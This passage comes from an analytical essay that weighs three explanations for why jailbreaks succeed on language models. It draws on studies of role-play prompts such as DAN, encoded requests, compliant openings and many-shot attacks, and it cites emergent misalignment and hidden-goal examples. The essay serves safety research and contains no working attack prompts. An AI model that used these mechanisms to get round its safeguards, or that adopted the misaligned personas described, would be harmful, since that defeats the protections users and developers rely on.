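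They also assign DAN to competing objectives. In their reading, its dense instructions exploit the training to follow instructions, and the fixed label at the start of each answer exploits pretraining in the same way as a prescribed opening. They did not test DAN, either whole or with parts removed. They call the four JailbreakChat prompts similar in spirit to DAN, but did not test any of them with the character removed. Their classification of DAN is therefore based on reading its text, and does not show whether the character does anything beyond providing a reason for more instructions.

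### Why a larger model might not help

Wei and colleagues expect neither failure to disappear as models grow. For competing objectives, they blame the quantity that training maximises. Their example is InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI model whose method they take GPT-4 to have inherited. In simplified form, its training maximised

reward − β × drift + γ × fit.

Reward measures how much people would prefer the answer, drift measures how far the model has moved from its earlier version, and fit measures how well it still predicts pretraining text. The constants β and γ set the weights of drift and fit. As long as they are above zero, training trades preferred answers against staying close to the earlier version, whatever the size of the model or the dataset.

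This shows that a trade-off exists, but not that it must be large enough to produce a harmful answer. A more capable model might reliably refuse harmful requests without doing much worse on the other terms. The four role-play prompts succeeded on 84% of attempts with GPT-3.5 and 45% with GPT-4, so at least some attacks that Wei and colleagues assign to competing objectives became less effective. OpenAI had also done more safety work on GPT-4, so we can't tell from this comparison how much of the drop came from the model's size.

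Scaling up a model could make mismatched generalization worse. GPT-4 could read a code that GPT-3.5 could not, and it refused requests written in that code less often than requests in plain English. Each new ability adds a kind of input that safety training has to cover. Wei and colleagues conclude that safety mechanisms need to be as sophisticated as the model they protect, because a filter cannot flag a message it cannot decode.

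### Later tests of the conflict

Wei and colleagues could not see OpenAI's or Anthropic's safety training data, so they relied partly on a technique's success to infer that the training did not cover it. With that reasoning, mismatched generalization can explain any successful jailbreak after the fact. Competing objectives has a similar weakness when the model's answer is the only evidence that one objective overrode the other. Researchers can test both explanations more directly on open models.

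*Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) tests how a compliant opening affects the words that follow. The tester supplies the first words of the answer, then blocks the model's access to them while it writes the next few. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, this lowered the probability of a compliant continuation by 17 percentage points in the base version, which has no safety training, and by 5.6 points in the safety-trained version. The model therefore depended on the opening even without safety training, which supports the step in Wei and colleagues' account where ordinary text prediction continues the answer.

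In the same experiment, safety training made a modest contribution. When compliance became less likely, 24% of the lost probability went to refusal in the safety-trained model, compared with 3% in the base model. The tester supplied the opening, so the experiment did not examine why a model would write one itself, an earlier step that user-shared prompts depend on.

Deng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal*, looked for this conflict inside versions of Llama 2 and Qwen2.5 with about 7 billion parameters. They studied an attack that manipulates where the user's message ends, so that the model treats harmful text as something to continue. They disabled attention heads, the small components that move information between positions in a text, and measured how the attack's success rate changed. They called a head a safety head if disabling it raised the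 rate, and a continuation head if disabling it lowered the rate.

Amplifying three safety attention heads fivefold in Llama 2 cut the jailbreak success rate on one test set from 16.0% to 4.4%, while amplifying three continuation heads raised it to 64.2%. Deng and colleagues interpret this as a competition between the model's tendency to continue text and its training to refuse. But they had named the heads by their effect on the success rate, so the opposite effects of amplification follow almost by definition. Many mechanisms also have some parts that promote an outcome and others that oppose it. A stronger test would check whether the continuation heads do the same job in harmless text.

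The researchers also tested whether the safety heads help models judge if a request is harmful. Llama 2 identified 89% of harmful requests normally and 51.5% with its safety heads disabled. Disabling Qwen's safety heads made no difference to its judgments, and the researchers conclude that Qwen's heads mainly control refusal. The study did not include role-play, so extending its conclusion to DAN would be a guess.

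### Later tests of coverage

Mismatched generalization is easier to test when researchers choose the safety data themselves. In *Leveraging Reasoning with Guidelines to Elicit and Utilize Knowledge*, Wang, Qin and colleagues (2025) took versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 without post-training and trained them to refuse plainly worded illegal requests and answer ordinary ones. They used either a small dataset (800 illegal and 2,500 ordinary requests) or a large one (5,000 and 30,000), neither of which contained jailbreak prompts. An automatic judge then measured the percentage of attacks that succeeded.

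| Test | 8B, small data | 8B, large data | 70B, small data | 70B, large data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain illegal requests | 7.5 | 3.5 | 11.0 | 1.5 |
| User-shared jailbreak prompts | 31.5 | 45.5 | 55.0 | 70.0 |
| Self Cipher | 50.0 | 58.0 | 96.5 | 94.5 |
| Past tense | 66.0 | 50.0 | 69.0 | 40.0 |
| Persuasion | 84.0 | 92.0 | 86.0 | 72.0 |

The columns give model size in billions of parameters. Self Cipher, despite its name, uses role-play and examples in ordinary language instead of a real code. The past-tense method involves asking how people used to do something.

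Refusal transferred well to new plain requests and poorly to everything else, as mismatched generalization predicts. More data of the same kind did not reliably close the gap. User-shared prompts succeeded more often after training on the larger dataset, at both model sizes. That dataset had about six times as many illegal requests and twelve times as many helpful ones, so stronger training to follow instructions may have made the models more likely to follow the instructions in these prompts. If so, the rise would be evidence for competing objectives. Separating the two explanations would require changing the amount of one kind of data at a time.

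The 70B models were also more vulnerable than the 8B models to user-shared prompts and Self Cipher, in line with Wei and colleagues' warning about scale. But with the large dataset, the 70B models were less vulnerable than the 8B models to past-tense and persuasive requests. The models differed in training as well as size, because Wang and colleagues adjusted all the parameters of the 8B models but used a lighter training method for the 70B models.

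Wang and colleagues also asked whether the models lacked the knowledge to refuse or had it and failed to use it. They drew many answers to each prompt and counted an attack as successful only if none of the answers was safe. With 64 answers per prompt, the success rate of user-shared prompts on the 8B model fell from 45.5% to 5%. They conclude that the model has enough safety-related knowledge but uses it unreliably. However, this measure is lenient to the model. If each answer has an independent 5% chance of being a refusal, the chance of at least one refusal in 64 is 1 − 0.95⁶⁴, or about 96%.

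Changing the training method gives stronger evidence. Wang and colleagues used the same illegal requests but trained the models to write a safety assessment first and base the final answer on it. With the large dataset, user-shared prompts succeeded only 4% of the time at both model sizes. The training data still contained no jailbreak prompts, so how far refusal extends depends on what a model learns from each request as well as on the range of requests.

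Training an 8B model on the small dataset to reason first, but without assessing or acting on its reasoning, reduced Self Cipher from 50% to 2.5%. User-shared prompts barely changed, from 31.5% to 30%. In one printed example, the model's reasoning described the request as illegal and harmful, then planned the two contrasting responses that the jailbreak prompt demanded. Missing coverage does not explain that answer well, because the model had identified the harm before complying. Competing objectives explains it better, although the prompt also assigned a character, and one example cannot show how often this happens.

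Broadening the safety data directly also appears to help. *Refusing Intent, Not Form* (2026) trained models on harmful requests in a variety of wrappers (the text or format around a request), then tested them on 15 attack families absent from training. The attacks' average success rate fell from 47.2% to 9.7% across three models. Mismatched generalization predicts this fall, but a model that refused more of everything would produce it too. Another training method in the same study reduced a Qwen model's needless refusals, so better safety does not always require more refusals overall.

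A gap in coverage can involve something as ordinary as grammar. *Mood Matters* (2026) found that refusal depended partly on whether a harmful request was phrased as a command. A model had answered some harmful requests phrased in other grammatical forms. When the researchers artificially strengthened an internal signal associated with commands, the model refused all of them. Harmless everyday commands did not trigger refusal, so refusal seems to have depended on harmful content and grammatical form together. This may help explain why past-tense requests succeeded so often in Wang and colleagues' tests.

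Languages provide another natural test because models understand some much better than others. Across ten languages, *Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize Across Languages?* (2025) found more unsafe responses in those where models were less accurate in general (rank correlation −0.70). English was the safest language for open models. In *TukaBench* (2026), a test set for African languages, prompts in those languages also drew fewer refusals than English ones, but open models often failed to understand them. As with GPT-3.5's trouble with encoded requests, a lower refusal rate does not mean that a model gave a harmful answer.

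*Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (Shida, Imai and Kansa, 2026) claims support for mismatched generalization because combining jailbreak techniques worked better than using single ones on an open-weight OpenAI model. This adds little evidence, since the study did not vary the model's safety training.

Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, used public data for both pretraining and safety training. They pretrained three models separately on each of 25 datasets, then made two safety-trained versions of each model, using the same examples in a different order. For each of the resulting 150 models, all with 1 billion parameters, they measured how often it failed to refuse each of about 3,200 jailbreak prompts. They then compared the models, correcting for chance variation in the answers.

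The contents of the training data cannot fully explain which prompts get past a model's refusals. Models built from the same pretraining run failed on almost the same prompts, with a correlation of 0.984. The correlation was 0.811 for models from different runs on the same data, and only slightly lower, 0.779, when the data also differed. The choice of pretraining data matters more for how often a model fails overall, accounting for about half of the differences in average vulnerability, though with a wide margin of error.

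The safety data in this study included user-written jailbreak prompts, and the researchers removed overlapping prompts from the test. The models still failed to refuse about 28% of the time, after correction for the judge's errors, so the example jailbreaks were not enough to cover new ones, at least for models this small. The most successful of 91 human-written jailbreak templates was the same in only 27% of comparisons between two pretraining runs on the same data. Chang and colleagues found that it was the same in 67% of comparisons when only the order of the safety examples had changed. A mechanism label based on one model may therefore not apply to another, even one trained on the same data.

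## How does persona selection explain a jailbreak?

Persona selection treats a chatbot's replies as the lines of a character, the Assistant, who declines harmful requests. A successful jailbreak prompt makes the next reply more likely to come from a different character or a less scrupulous version of the Assistant. The idea predates ChatGPT and originally described models that had no assistant training.

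### Simulators and Waluigis

In September 2022, a writer using the name Janus argued in the essay "Simulators" that a language model predicts text, which often means predicting what some character would say or do. The character may have goals, but the model would predict a character with the opposite goals just as readily. Janus distinguished this from the AI systems earlier theorists had imagined, which would pursue goals, follow orders or answer questions. Alexander (2023), in *Janus' simulators*, applied the argument to chatbots. He argued that training a model to be helpful and harmless fixes it in one role but leaves it a simulator, so even its statements about itself are part of the role.

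Nardo (2023), in *The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)*, turned this into a theory of prompts. A model starts by assigning some probability to every kind of text it has learned to predict. Each line of a prompt then raises the probability of the kinds of text likely to contain that line and lowers that of the others, roughly following Bayes' rule. To get a certain behaviour, a user has to write a prompt that would be unlikely to appear in any text where that behaviour doesn't follow.

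A prompt therefore supplies clues, and the model need not take its claims at face value. Nardo imagines a character called Jane with an IQ of 9000 and perfect honesty. This description suggests bad fiction, where supposed geniuses make silly mistakes, so it could make Jane's answers worse. Adding an assurance that the story is true doesn't help, because the assurance could be part of the fiction too. By the same reasoning, announcing a special mode in a jailbreak prompt can work only by making a certain kind of text more likely.

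Nardo's title refers to Waluigi, the villainous counterpart of Luigi in Nintendo's games. Nardo proposes that training a model to have a desirable trait makes the opposite trait easier to bring out. One reason is that texts which state a rule often go on to show someone breaking it. Another is that stories tend to pair heroes with their opposites. Nardo also argues that once a character has been described, describing its opposite takes little extra information. Picking one character out of a million takes about 20 yes-or-no choices, since 2²⁰ is roughly a million, and reversing that character's traits takes only one more.

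DAN seems to fit this explanation well. Know Your Meme quotes posts from February 2023 in which Janus describes DAN as a figure that ChatGPT's restrictions naturally evoke. A model without safety training can also "do anything", but it has no restrictions to defy. The *Waluigi Effect* reference page on LessWrong, the forum where Nardo published, counts most chatbot jailbreaks as examples of the effect. That claim is harder to defend for prompts that don't include a rebellious character.

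*Thoughts on the Waluigi Effect* disputes the general rule that training for a trait makes its opposite easier to bring out. This should not happen if the trait is simple and both it and its opposite are already in the pretraining text. Nardo's own argument from description length supports this objection. If a rude character takes only two choices to specify from scratch, starting from a polite one saves at most one choice.

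Nardo also conjectures that long conversations tend to end with the model playing the rebel, because one bad reply rules out a character who always behaves well, but a good reply doesn't rule out a rebel in disguise. This works only if the disguise is perfect. Otherwise, good replies are evidence against the rebel, so a long conversation can also make the rebel less likely. Suppose the two characters start equally likely and the rebel misbehaves in one reply out of ten. After 20 good replies, the odds on the rebel are 0.9²⁰ to 1, a probability of about 11%.

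### From training to a role-play jailbreak

Marks and colleagues keep the view of prompts as evidence and extend it to training. Their account has five steps:

1. Pretraining leaves the model with many possible characters, and with many hypotheses about what the Assistant is like. It might be helpful, rude or manipulative.
2. Each post-training example counts as evidence. Versions of the Assistant that would have given the desired reply gain weight, and the others lose it.
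3. Training leaves a range of possible Assistants, some much more likely than others.
4. The conversation so far is further evidence, and it shifts the weights again.
5. The model writes what the resulting character would say.

A role-play jailbreak follows from the last two steps. Safety training has put most of the probability on an Assistant who declines harmful requests. The prompt then introduces another character, with a name, a manner of speaking and a disregard for rules. In the stories and scripts of the pretraining text, the lines after such an introduction usually belong to that character. A refusal of the forbidden request would be out of character, so an answer becomes more likely than a refusal.

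For this to happen, the new evidence has to outweigh the training. *The Assistant Axis* describes internal measurements suggesting that post-training ties models only loosely to their default persona. Developers can strengthen the opposing evidence through training. Anthropic appears to have trained Claude v1.3 against harmful role-play, which would have taught the model that its Assistant declines such roles. This is consistent with the fact that most role-play prompts failed on that model.

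The "different character" may be a new character that replaces the Assistant, the Assistant with different traits, or a part the Assistant acts while keeping its own values. Marks and colleagues draw a similar distinction about training, comparing a child praised for bullying, who learns to bully, with a child praised for playing a bully in a school play, who learns to act. An Assistant that is only acting might still give harmful instructions as part of the performance. The prompt has then changed what the Assistant thinks it is doing rather than which character is speaking, and the transcript alone may not show the difference.

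### Evidence from training and behaviour

Most of Marks and colleagues' evidence comes from training experiments, not from jailbreaks. The best-known example is emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow bad behavior makes it misbehave broadly. Betley and colleagues trained a model to write insecure code for simple programming tasks, and it began to express a desire to harm people. According to the persona account, someone who slips security holes into other people's code is more likely to be malicious in general, so the training gave malicious characters more weight.

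Training on the same insecure code no longer causes broad misbehaviour when the user explicitly asks for it. Writing insecure code on request is ordinary obedience, so it is weak evidence about the writer's character.

Two other experiments are closer to jailbreaks because a cue in the prompt brings out a character. Betley and colleagues trained a model to respond like the good Terminator of the second film. When told the year was 1984, when the first film is set, it behaved like that film's evil Terminator. Berglund and colleagues trained a model on many paraphrased statements that an AI assistant called Pangolin replies in German. The model saw no examples of these replies, yet it answered in German when told to respond as Pangolin. A short cue can therefore bring out behaviour that training never demonstrated. But the researchers had put the facts about Pangolin in the training data themselves,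 so the experiment doesn't show how much of DAN's success comes from its character.

Marks and colleagues also cite examples from ordinary behaviour. Claude has written of "our ancestors" when explaining why humans crave sugar. A Claude model running a vending-machine business told a customer that it was wearing a blazer and tie. When testers started Claude Opus 4's reply with a thought about hiding a secret goal, the model gave the goal as making paperclips, a stock example from writing about dangerous AI. Marks and colleagues consider it very unlikely that post-training rewarded that goal. These cases suggest that models draw on characters from pretraining, although ordinary text prediction would also favour a familiar ending to a sentence about an AI's secret goal.

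A commenter on Marks and colleagues' post objected that they could have explained the opposite results just as easily. Most people who write insecure code are careless rather than malicious, so the account would also have seemed to be supported if the model had stayed harmless.

One author replied that the relevant comparison is with the same model before the training. If one programmer in a thousand is malicious, and malicious programmers write such code 20 times as often as the rest, then seeing the code raises the probability of malice from 0.1% to about 2%. He noted that broad malice is indeed rare in these models, but more common than before training. He also argued that the examples looked too blatant for ordinary carelessness, which the commenter disputed.

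The commenter conceded that another of Betley and colleagues' results was harder to explain away. A model trained to use archaic bird names began answering other questions as if it were the 19th century. He still asked for surprising predictions made in advance. Explaining jailbreaks by persona selection has the same problem, since it is easy to think of a suitable character once a prompt has worked.

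### What the 2026 account says about jailbreaks

Marks and colleagues apply persona selection to many-shot jailbreaks, which put examples of compliance before the forbidden request. They treat the examples as overwhelming evidence that this Assistant complies with everything. The prompt doesn't need to introduce a new persona such as DAN, because the examples change what the Assistant appears to be like. If they are right, the effect should grow as examples accumulate and weaken if the same examples appear as quotations from an unrelated speaker. Growth alone wouldn't distinguish their explanation from a general tendency to copy patterns.

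Persona selection explains compliant openings by consistency: once a reply has begun helpfully, a helpful continuation fits the speaker better than a sudden refusal. Wei and colleagues explained this effect by what usually follows such an opening in pretraining text. But models don't always stay consistent. Marks and colleagues report that Claude Haiku 4.5, asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, confirmed the sum in its reasoning, answered that it was incorrect, and then reversed itself. They suggest that the model was combining conflicting beliefs about the Assistant.

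Nonsense strings are harder for persona selection to explain. Zou and colleagues used the internals of open models to search for text that would make the models comply, and found strings with no obvious meaning. Marks and colleagues doubt that such a string makes a compliant Assistant seem more likely, and acknowledge that this appears to conflict with their account. They answer that the string exploits a bug in the model, which distorts its portrayal of the Assistant and produces a compliant opening. The model then continues to comply to stay consistent with that opening. They compare this to changing a character's behaviour by getting the story's author drunk.

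On that reading, persona selection explains how the answer continues but not how the string produced the opening. The account similarly explains some odd mistakes, such as ranking 9.11 above 9.9, as failed attempts to portray a competent Assistant. This is plausible, because a character can't know more than the model that portrays it. But if every jailbreak without a suitable character is treated as a failed portrayal, no jailbreak could be evidence against the account.

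A model can also stop portraying the Assistant. Nasr and colleagues found that asking a chatbot to repeat one word many times could make its output degenerate into something like pretraining text. Claude Opus 4.5 once received a message that looked like a placeholder from a computer program, and replied with the rest of a program. Marks and colleagues infer that the model treated the conversation as code.

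### Does refusal belong to the Assistant?

Marks and colleagues are confident that persona selection is an important part of how current assistants behave, but less sure that it is a complete explanation. The views they consider range from one in which the model has its own goals behind the Assistant persona to one in which the model is a neutral simulation engine and any goals belong to the characters. They also consider that a simple mechanism might choose which character speaks, or that the model might simulate a whole story in which a well-meaning Assistant goes bad.

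For jailbreaks, it matters most whether refusal is only a trait of the Assistant, and some of Marks and colleagues' own observations suggest it isn't. Outside the chat format, Claude models usually continue text much as a pretrained model would. When Claude Opus 4.6 received a request for a poem without the chat format, it treated the request as part of a data file and continued the file. But when Claude Sonnet 4.5 received the start of a list of instructions for making a biological weapon, also without the chat format, it always changed the subject, so it refused, or did something like refusing, even though no Assistant seemed to be speaking.

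In a related test, Sonnet 4.5 had to finish a user's message in which a coin toss decided between a task the model prefers and one it avoids. In the printed example, it gave the outcome leading to the preferred task a probability of 88% and the other 1%. The preference appeared across 50 variants, while the pretrained version of the model was typically close to even. One proposed explanation is that the Assistant's traits carry over into everything the model writes, and another is that the model itself has acquired similar preferences. Post-training may also add something like a content filter, and the few internal features specific to post-trained models often relate to refusal.

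If the Assistant's caution carries over to other characters, getting the model to play a new character won't necessarily remove it. If refusal works partly as a filter, a prompt could get past the filter while the model is still speaking as the Assistant. Persona selection would then correctly describe which character is speaking, but it wouldn't explain why the model failed to refuse.

The account could also become less accurate as post-training grows. Marks and colleagues saw no such decline during 2025 but consider it possible. One commenter expects longer training to distort the Assistant until it no longer resembles a character from pretraining. *I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* accepts that the account seems to work for current models but doubts that it is a sound basis for making superintelligent ones safe.

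### An encoded request with no character

Some jailbreaks write a forbidden request in Base64 without assigning a role or telling a story. In Wei and colleagues' tests, GPT-4 answered such requests more often than plain ones, especially when the answer had to be encoded too. Marks and colleagues don't discuss encoded jailbreaks.

Besides the missing character, persona selection has trouble explaining why refusal did not fully extend to encoded requests. Much of the evidence for persona selection comes from training that spreads widely, as when training on insecure code makes a model malicious in general. If safety training had taught GPT-4 that its Assistant was a person who refuses to help with crimes, the model should have refused in any code it could read, just as a person who refuses in English would also refuse in French. GPT-4 did refuse most encoded requests, but less often than plain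 ones.

One reply is that encoding implies a different kind of document. Base64 often appears in email attachments and program data, which don't contain refusals. The Claude model that took a message for code shows that an unusual input can have this effect. But that model responded by writing code, whereas a successful encoded jailbreak produces an answer to the question. For the reply to work, the encoding must therefore imply a document in which someone decodes questions and answers them, such as a puzzle forum.

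Another reply is that encoding implies a different speaker. People who exchange coded messages may be hobbyists or have something to hide, and neither group is likely to answer like a customer-service assistant. If so, the same speaker should also show up in encoded conversations about harmless subjects, through changes in tone or in how the model describes itself. A plain-English prompt that suggests the same speaker should also weaken refusal. And a newly invented code, which no community uses, should be less effective than a familiar one that the model reads equally well.

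Mismatched generalization predicts no such disadvantage for the invented code, since safety training is, if anything, less likely to have covered it. The comparison is a fair test only if defenders of the persona reply say beforehand which speaker each code suggests. Otherwise they could decide afterwards that every code suggests secrecy.

Defenders of persona selection could instead say that safety training contained too few encoded requests to establish how the Assistant treats them, so the model would fall back on other characters from pretraining. Unless they specify which characters, this explanation restates mismatched generalization in terms of personas. Naming the characters would make it testable in the same way as the claim about a different speaker.

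The failure could also be a bug, in which the model is still portraying a cautious Assistant but doesn't recognise the harm because the request is hard to decode. If so, models should refuse more often as the code becomes easier to decode, at least if they can already read it. Another test is to ask the model to judge whether encoded requests are harmful without answering them. If it reliably recognised the harm but still complied when asked to answer, difficulty in reading would not explain the failure.

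*I Am Large, I Contain Multitudes* offers a way to look for a persona that nobody has described. The experiment kept a series of nonsensical questions the same, changed only the yes-or-no answers that followed them, and measured how closely the model then matched a persona. Signals in the model's later layers shifted in similar directions to its behaviour, but those in earlier layers often did not, and the early effects have not been interpreted. A similar measure on harmless encoded conversations could show whether encoding shifts a model towards any recognisable persona. If it does, researchers could then check whether the codes that cause the largest shifts also weaken refusal the most.

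## Are the three explanations rivals?

Competing objectives and persona selection can describe the same change, while mismatched generalization describes a different one. This is because a formula for what reward training aims at splits a model's tendency to comply into a part inherited from pretraining and a part added by reward training.

### The target of reward training

Post-training usually includes reinforcement learning. The model writes responses, a scoring system gives each one a reward, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out that reward alone is a bad target, because the best strategy would be to produce the highest-scoring text every time. Developers therefore commonly add a penalty for drifting from the earlier model. This is the penalty that Wei and colleagues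 blame for competing objectives.

For a single prompt, let π₀(y) be the pretrained model's probability of giving response y, π(y) the new model's probability, and r(y) the reward. Training looks for the π that maximises

Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log(π(y) / π₀(y)).

The first sum is the average reward. The second is the KL divergence, which is zero when the two models agree and grows as they move apart. The constant β sets the size of the penalty. The best possible π is

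π*(y) = π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1.

*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives a short derivation. Add a multiplier λ for the requirement that the probabilities sum to 1, and set the derivative for each response to zero:

r(y) − β [log(π(y)/π₀(y)) + 1] + λ = 0.

Rearranging gives log π(y) = log π₀(y) + r(y)/β + a constant. The constant is the same for every response, so taking exponentials yields the formula.

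Korbak and colleagues read this as Bayes' rule. The pretrained model is the prior, the reward is the evidence, and the trained model is the posterior. A small β makes the evidence strong, so training can change the model a lot. This resembles the persona account, where each training example is evidence about the Assistant. But here the evidence is about responses, and the formula has no term for characters.

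### The odds of complying

Now sort the responses to a forbidden request into those that comply and those that refuse. Suppose every complying response earns the same reward, r_C, and every refusal earns r_R. Add up π* over each group and divide one total by the other. Z cancels, leaving

P*(comply) / P*(refuse) = [P₀(comply) / P₀(refuse)] × exp((r_C − r_R)/β).

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

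log-odds of complying = pretrained log-odds + (r_C − r_R)/β.

Log-odds of 0 mean that complying and refusing are equally likely, and negative values mean that refusing is more likely. The last term, the scaled gap, is the reward gap divided by β. Safety training rewards refusing harmful requests, which makes the gap negative.

*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) derives the same relation for tasks with right and wrong answers. To make a model right 90% of the time, the scaled gap in favour of right answers must be 4.4 if the earlier model was right 10% of the time, but only 2.2 if it was right half the time. By the same arithmetic, if training pushes equally hard on every prompt, the model will end up refusing least on the prompts where the pretrained model was least likely to refuse.

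An invented example shows how two jailbreak prompts can work through different terms. One demands a compliant opening, and the other encodes the request.

| Prompt | Pretrained log-odds | Scaled gap | Sum | Complies before training | Complies after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 0 | −4 | −4 | 50% | 1.8% |
| Format demand | 5 | −4 | 1 | 99.3% | 73% |
| Encoded request | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 50% | 38% |

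Log-odds of L correspond to a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−L)). The format demand adds 5 to the pretrained term because refusals rarely follow the opening it demands in pretraining text. The push from training against compliance is as strong as before, but it no longer outweighs the pretrained term. Encoding weakens the push from training and leaves the pretrained term unchanged.

The same change in log-odds can produce very different changes in compliance, so a technique can look powerful on one request and nearly useless on another. If the plain request had started at log-odds of −8 instead of −4, the same format demand would have raised compliance only to 4.7%.

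Real prompts don't separate the explanations as neatly as the example does. Competing objectives also covers training to follow instructions, which works partly through the reward. A refusal that ignores a harmless instruction about how to begin may earn less reward, which narrows the gap. Wei and colleagues' explanation of a prescribed opening involves both terms, since training to follow instructions produces the opening and pretraining then favours an answer. Rewards also vary within each group of responses. The exact formula averages exp(r/β) separately over the complying responses and the refusals, weighted by their pretrained probabilities, so a prompt can also change the gap by changing which kinds of answer are likely within a group.

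### One change, two descriptions

Suppose the pretrained model is a mixture of two characters, one who always complies and one who always refuses. If the complying character has weight w, then P₀(comply) = w, and the pretrained log-odds are

log(w / (1 − w)).

A weight of 0.5 gives 0, and a weight of 0.993 gives 5. Moving the complying character's weight from 0.5 to 0.993 therefore has the same effect as the format demand, and the trained model complies 73% of the time either way.

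By Bayes' rule, a prompt multiplies the odds of one character over another by how much more likely its text is given the first character than the second. Adding 5 to the log-odds multiplies the odds by e⁵, or about 148. Someone who favours competing objectives would say that refusals rarely follow this kind of opening, while someone who favours persona selection would say that the opening belongs to a speaker who rarely refuses. Both are describing the same regularity in the pretraining text, and they put the same number into the formula.

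A model's output can always be divided into characters, so a jailbreak's success can't show that such a division exists inside the model. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, write a model's output as a mixture of well-behaved and ill-behaved components, whose weights change with the prompt. They observe that any split of the output into two components makes one better behaved than the other, unless the two behave equally well. The simplest such split puts all complying responses in one component and all refusals in the other, so the complying "character" has no trait except that it complied. Their theorems require more than such a split, including that the components' predictions keep differing as the text continues.

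As with encoded requests, the persona explanation becomes testable if its defenders describe the character in advance. If a prompt brings out a character who swears and boasts, the model's output should contain more swearing and boasting, and the model should also comply more often. But a correct prediction would not count against the competing-objectives explanation, which takes the pretrained model's whole distribution of text as given, including the swearing. Behaviour can therefore rule out a particular character, but it cannot show that persona selection is a better explanation than competing objectives.

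The best-fitting models of persona prompts have the same limitation. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) gave Llama 3.1 8B up to 128 example answers that fit a trait such as narcissism, then measured how likely its next answer was to match. They also pushed the model towards the trait by changing its internal activations. They predicted the log-odds of a matching answer by adding terms for the starting point, the number of examples and the strength of the push. The predictions correlated 0.98 with held-out measurements.

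This is good evidence that such influences add up on the log-odds scale, at least on average. It is weaker evidence for characters, because Bigelow and colleagues equated the model's belief in a persona with its probability of giving a matching answer and did not measure the belief separately. They also got similar results on a task with no persona, where the examples swapped the labels "positive", "negative" and "neutral".

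In a mixture, a prompt can also change how a character behaves, not just how much weight each character gets. *R²A* (2026) separates persona selection (which character is likely) from persona realization (what the character then writes). In the example, if the complying character refuses 1% of the time, changing its weight can raise the pretrained log-odds to at most log(0.99/0.01), or about 4.6. To reach 5, the prompt would also have to change how a character behaves. *R²A* describes this separation as functional, so selection and realization need not be distinct parts of the model.

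### Mismatched generalization and the other term

In the example, encoding changes only the scaled gap. The finished model's compliance rate is not enough to show this, because a sum of 1 could come from 5 − 4 or from 1.5 − 0.5. Testing the pretrained model on the same prompts would distinguish mismatched generalization from the other two explanations. The pretrained model would comply with the encoded request as often as with the plain one, but it would comply 99.3% of the time under the format demand, as the other two explanations both predict.

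The comparison is harder with real models. A pretrained model may continue a request instead of replying to it, although Marks and colleagues describe getting it to reply as an assistant by formatting the input as a dialogue, sometimes after sample conversations. Encoding a request may also change the pretrained term by suggesting a different kind of document. Some responses neither comply nor refuse, as when GPT-3.5 could not read the encoded requests. The log-odds still compare compliance with refusal, but converting them to a probability overstates the overall compliance rate.

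Persona selection covers the encoded request only if we apply it to the finished model, where the complying character has a weight of 0.38, and that weight only restates the compliance rate. In the pretrained model, the character's weight is 0.5 with or without encoding, so the prompt did nothing to bring it out, and training suppressed it less when the request was encoded.

Korbak and colleagues distinguish choosing the wrong target from failing to reach the right one, and an encoded request could get through for either reason. A scoring system that cannot read encoded text might give a harmful answer nearly the same reward as a refusal. The target is then wrong, and more training with the same rewards would not help. Alternatively, the scoring system might recognise the harm, but training never included an encoded request. Wei and colleagues' definition of mismatched generalization fits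 this second case best. An encoded request that gets through does not show which of the two happened.

### Limits of the formula

Real training does not reach the optimum. Dymetman gives two reasons: the model may be unable to represent the ideal probabilities, and training may not find the best version the model can represent. Dymetman illustrates the first with a tiny model that could produce 27 sequences, nine of them correct. With a weak penalty (β = 0.1), training put 97% of the probability on one correct sequence, whereas the formula would have kept all nine in their original proportions.

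Similarly, safety training might achieve the intended refusal rate using only a few stock phrases. A prompt that forbids those phrases would then work better than the formula predicts, because the model would have few other ways to refuse. Dymetman's model was not trained to refuse, so this is only a possibility.

The penalty may also matter less in practice than in theory. According to *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), training approaches a Bayesian update only as it converges, and an explicit penalty often makes little difference compared with stopping training early. Dymetman notes that some recent work on training models to reason drops the penalty, so the formula, which divides by β, no longer applies.

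Researchers can still compare how close two models are to the optimum. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) shows that a model's score, its average reward minus the penalty, falls linearly as its KL divergence from the optimum grows. So if two models are tested on the same prompts with the same rewards and β, the one with the higher score is closer. But the score covers only the prompts tested.

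For jailbreaks, the most serious limit concerns prompts absent from training. The formula gives the best response to each prompt separately. It doesn't describe how training on one prompt affects another, so it guarantees nothing about prompts left out of training. For those prompts, we can still subtract the pretrained log-odds from the finished model's log-odds and call the difference a scaled gap, but we can no longer derive that difference from the rewards. In the example, −0.5 is an assumption about how poorly refusal carried over to encoded requests. The −4 for the format demand is also an assumption. If training included no such demands, refusal might have carried over poorly to them too, and mismatched generalization would be part of the explanation for both prompts.

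The persona account predicts that the model will refuse such prompts whenever the Assistant is still replying. This prediction is firmest in a strict version of the account, in which fine-tuning only reweights the pretrained model's hypotheses about who wrote the text. Marks and colleagues think this version is somewhat too strong for the evidence.

### What would make them rivals

The explanations become rivals when they make claims about internal causes. In an example from Marks and colleagues, developers train a model to answer questions well but deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. This denial has two possible causes. The model might portray Alice, who knows the results and lies about them. Or it might usually portray Alice but switch to Bob, whose knowledge ends in 2020, whenever the Olympics come up. The denial could be identical in both cases. Follow-up questions about other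 recent events might expose Bob, but not if the model switched back to Alice to answer them.

For a jailbreak, the three explanations could make these competing claims:

- Persona selection: the model internally represents who is speaking, and the prompt causes compliance by changing that representation. Restoring the original speaker should restore refusal.
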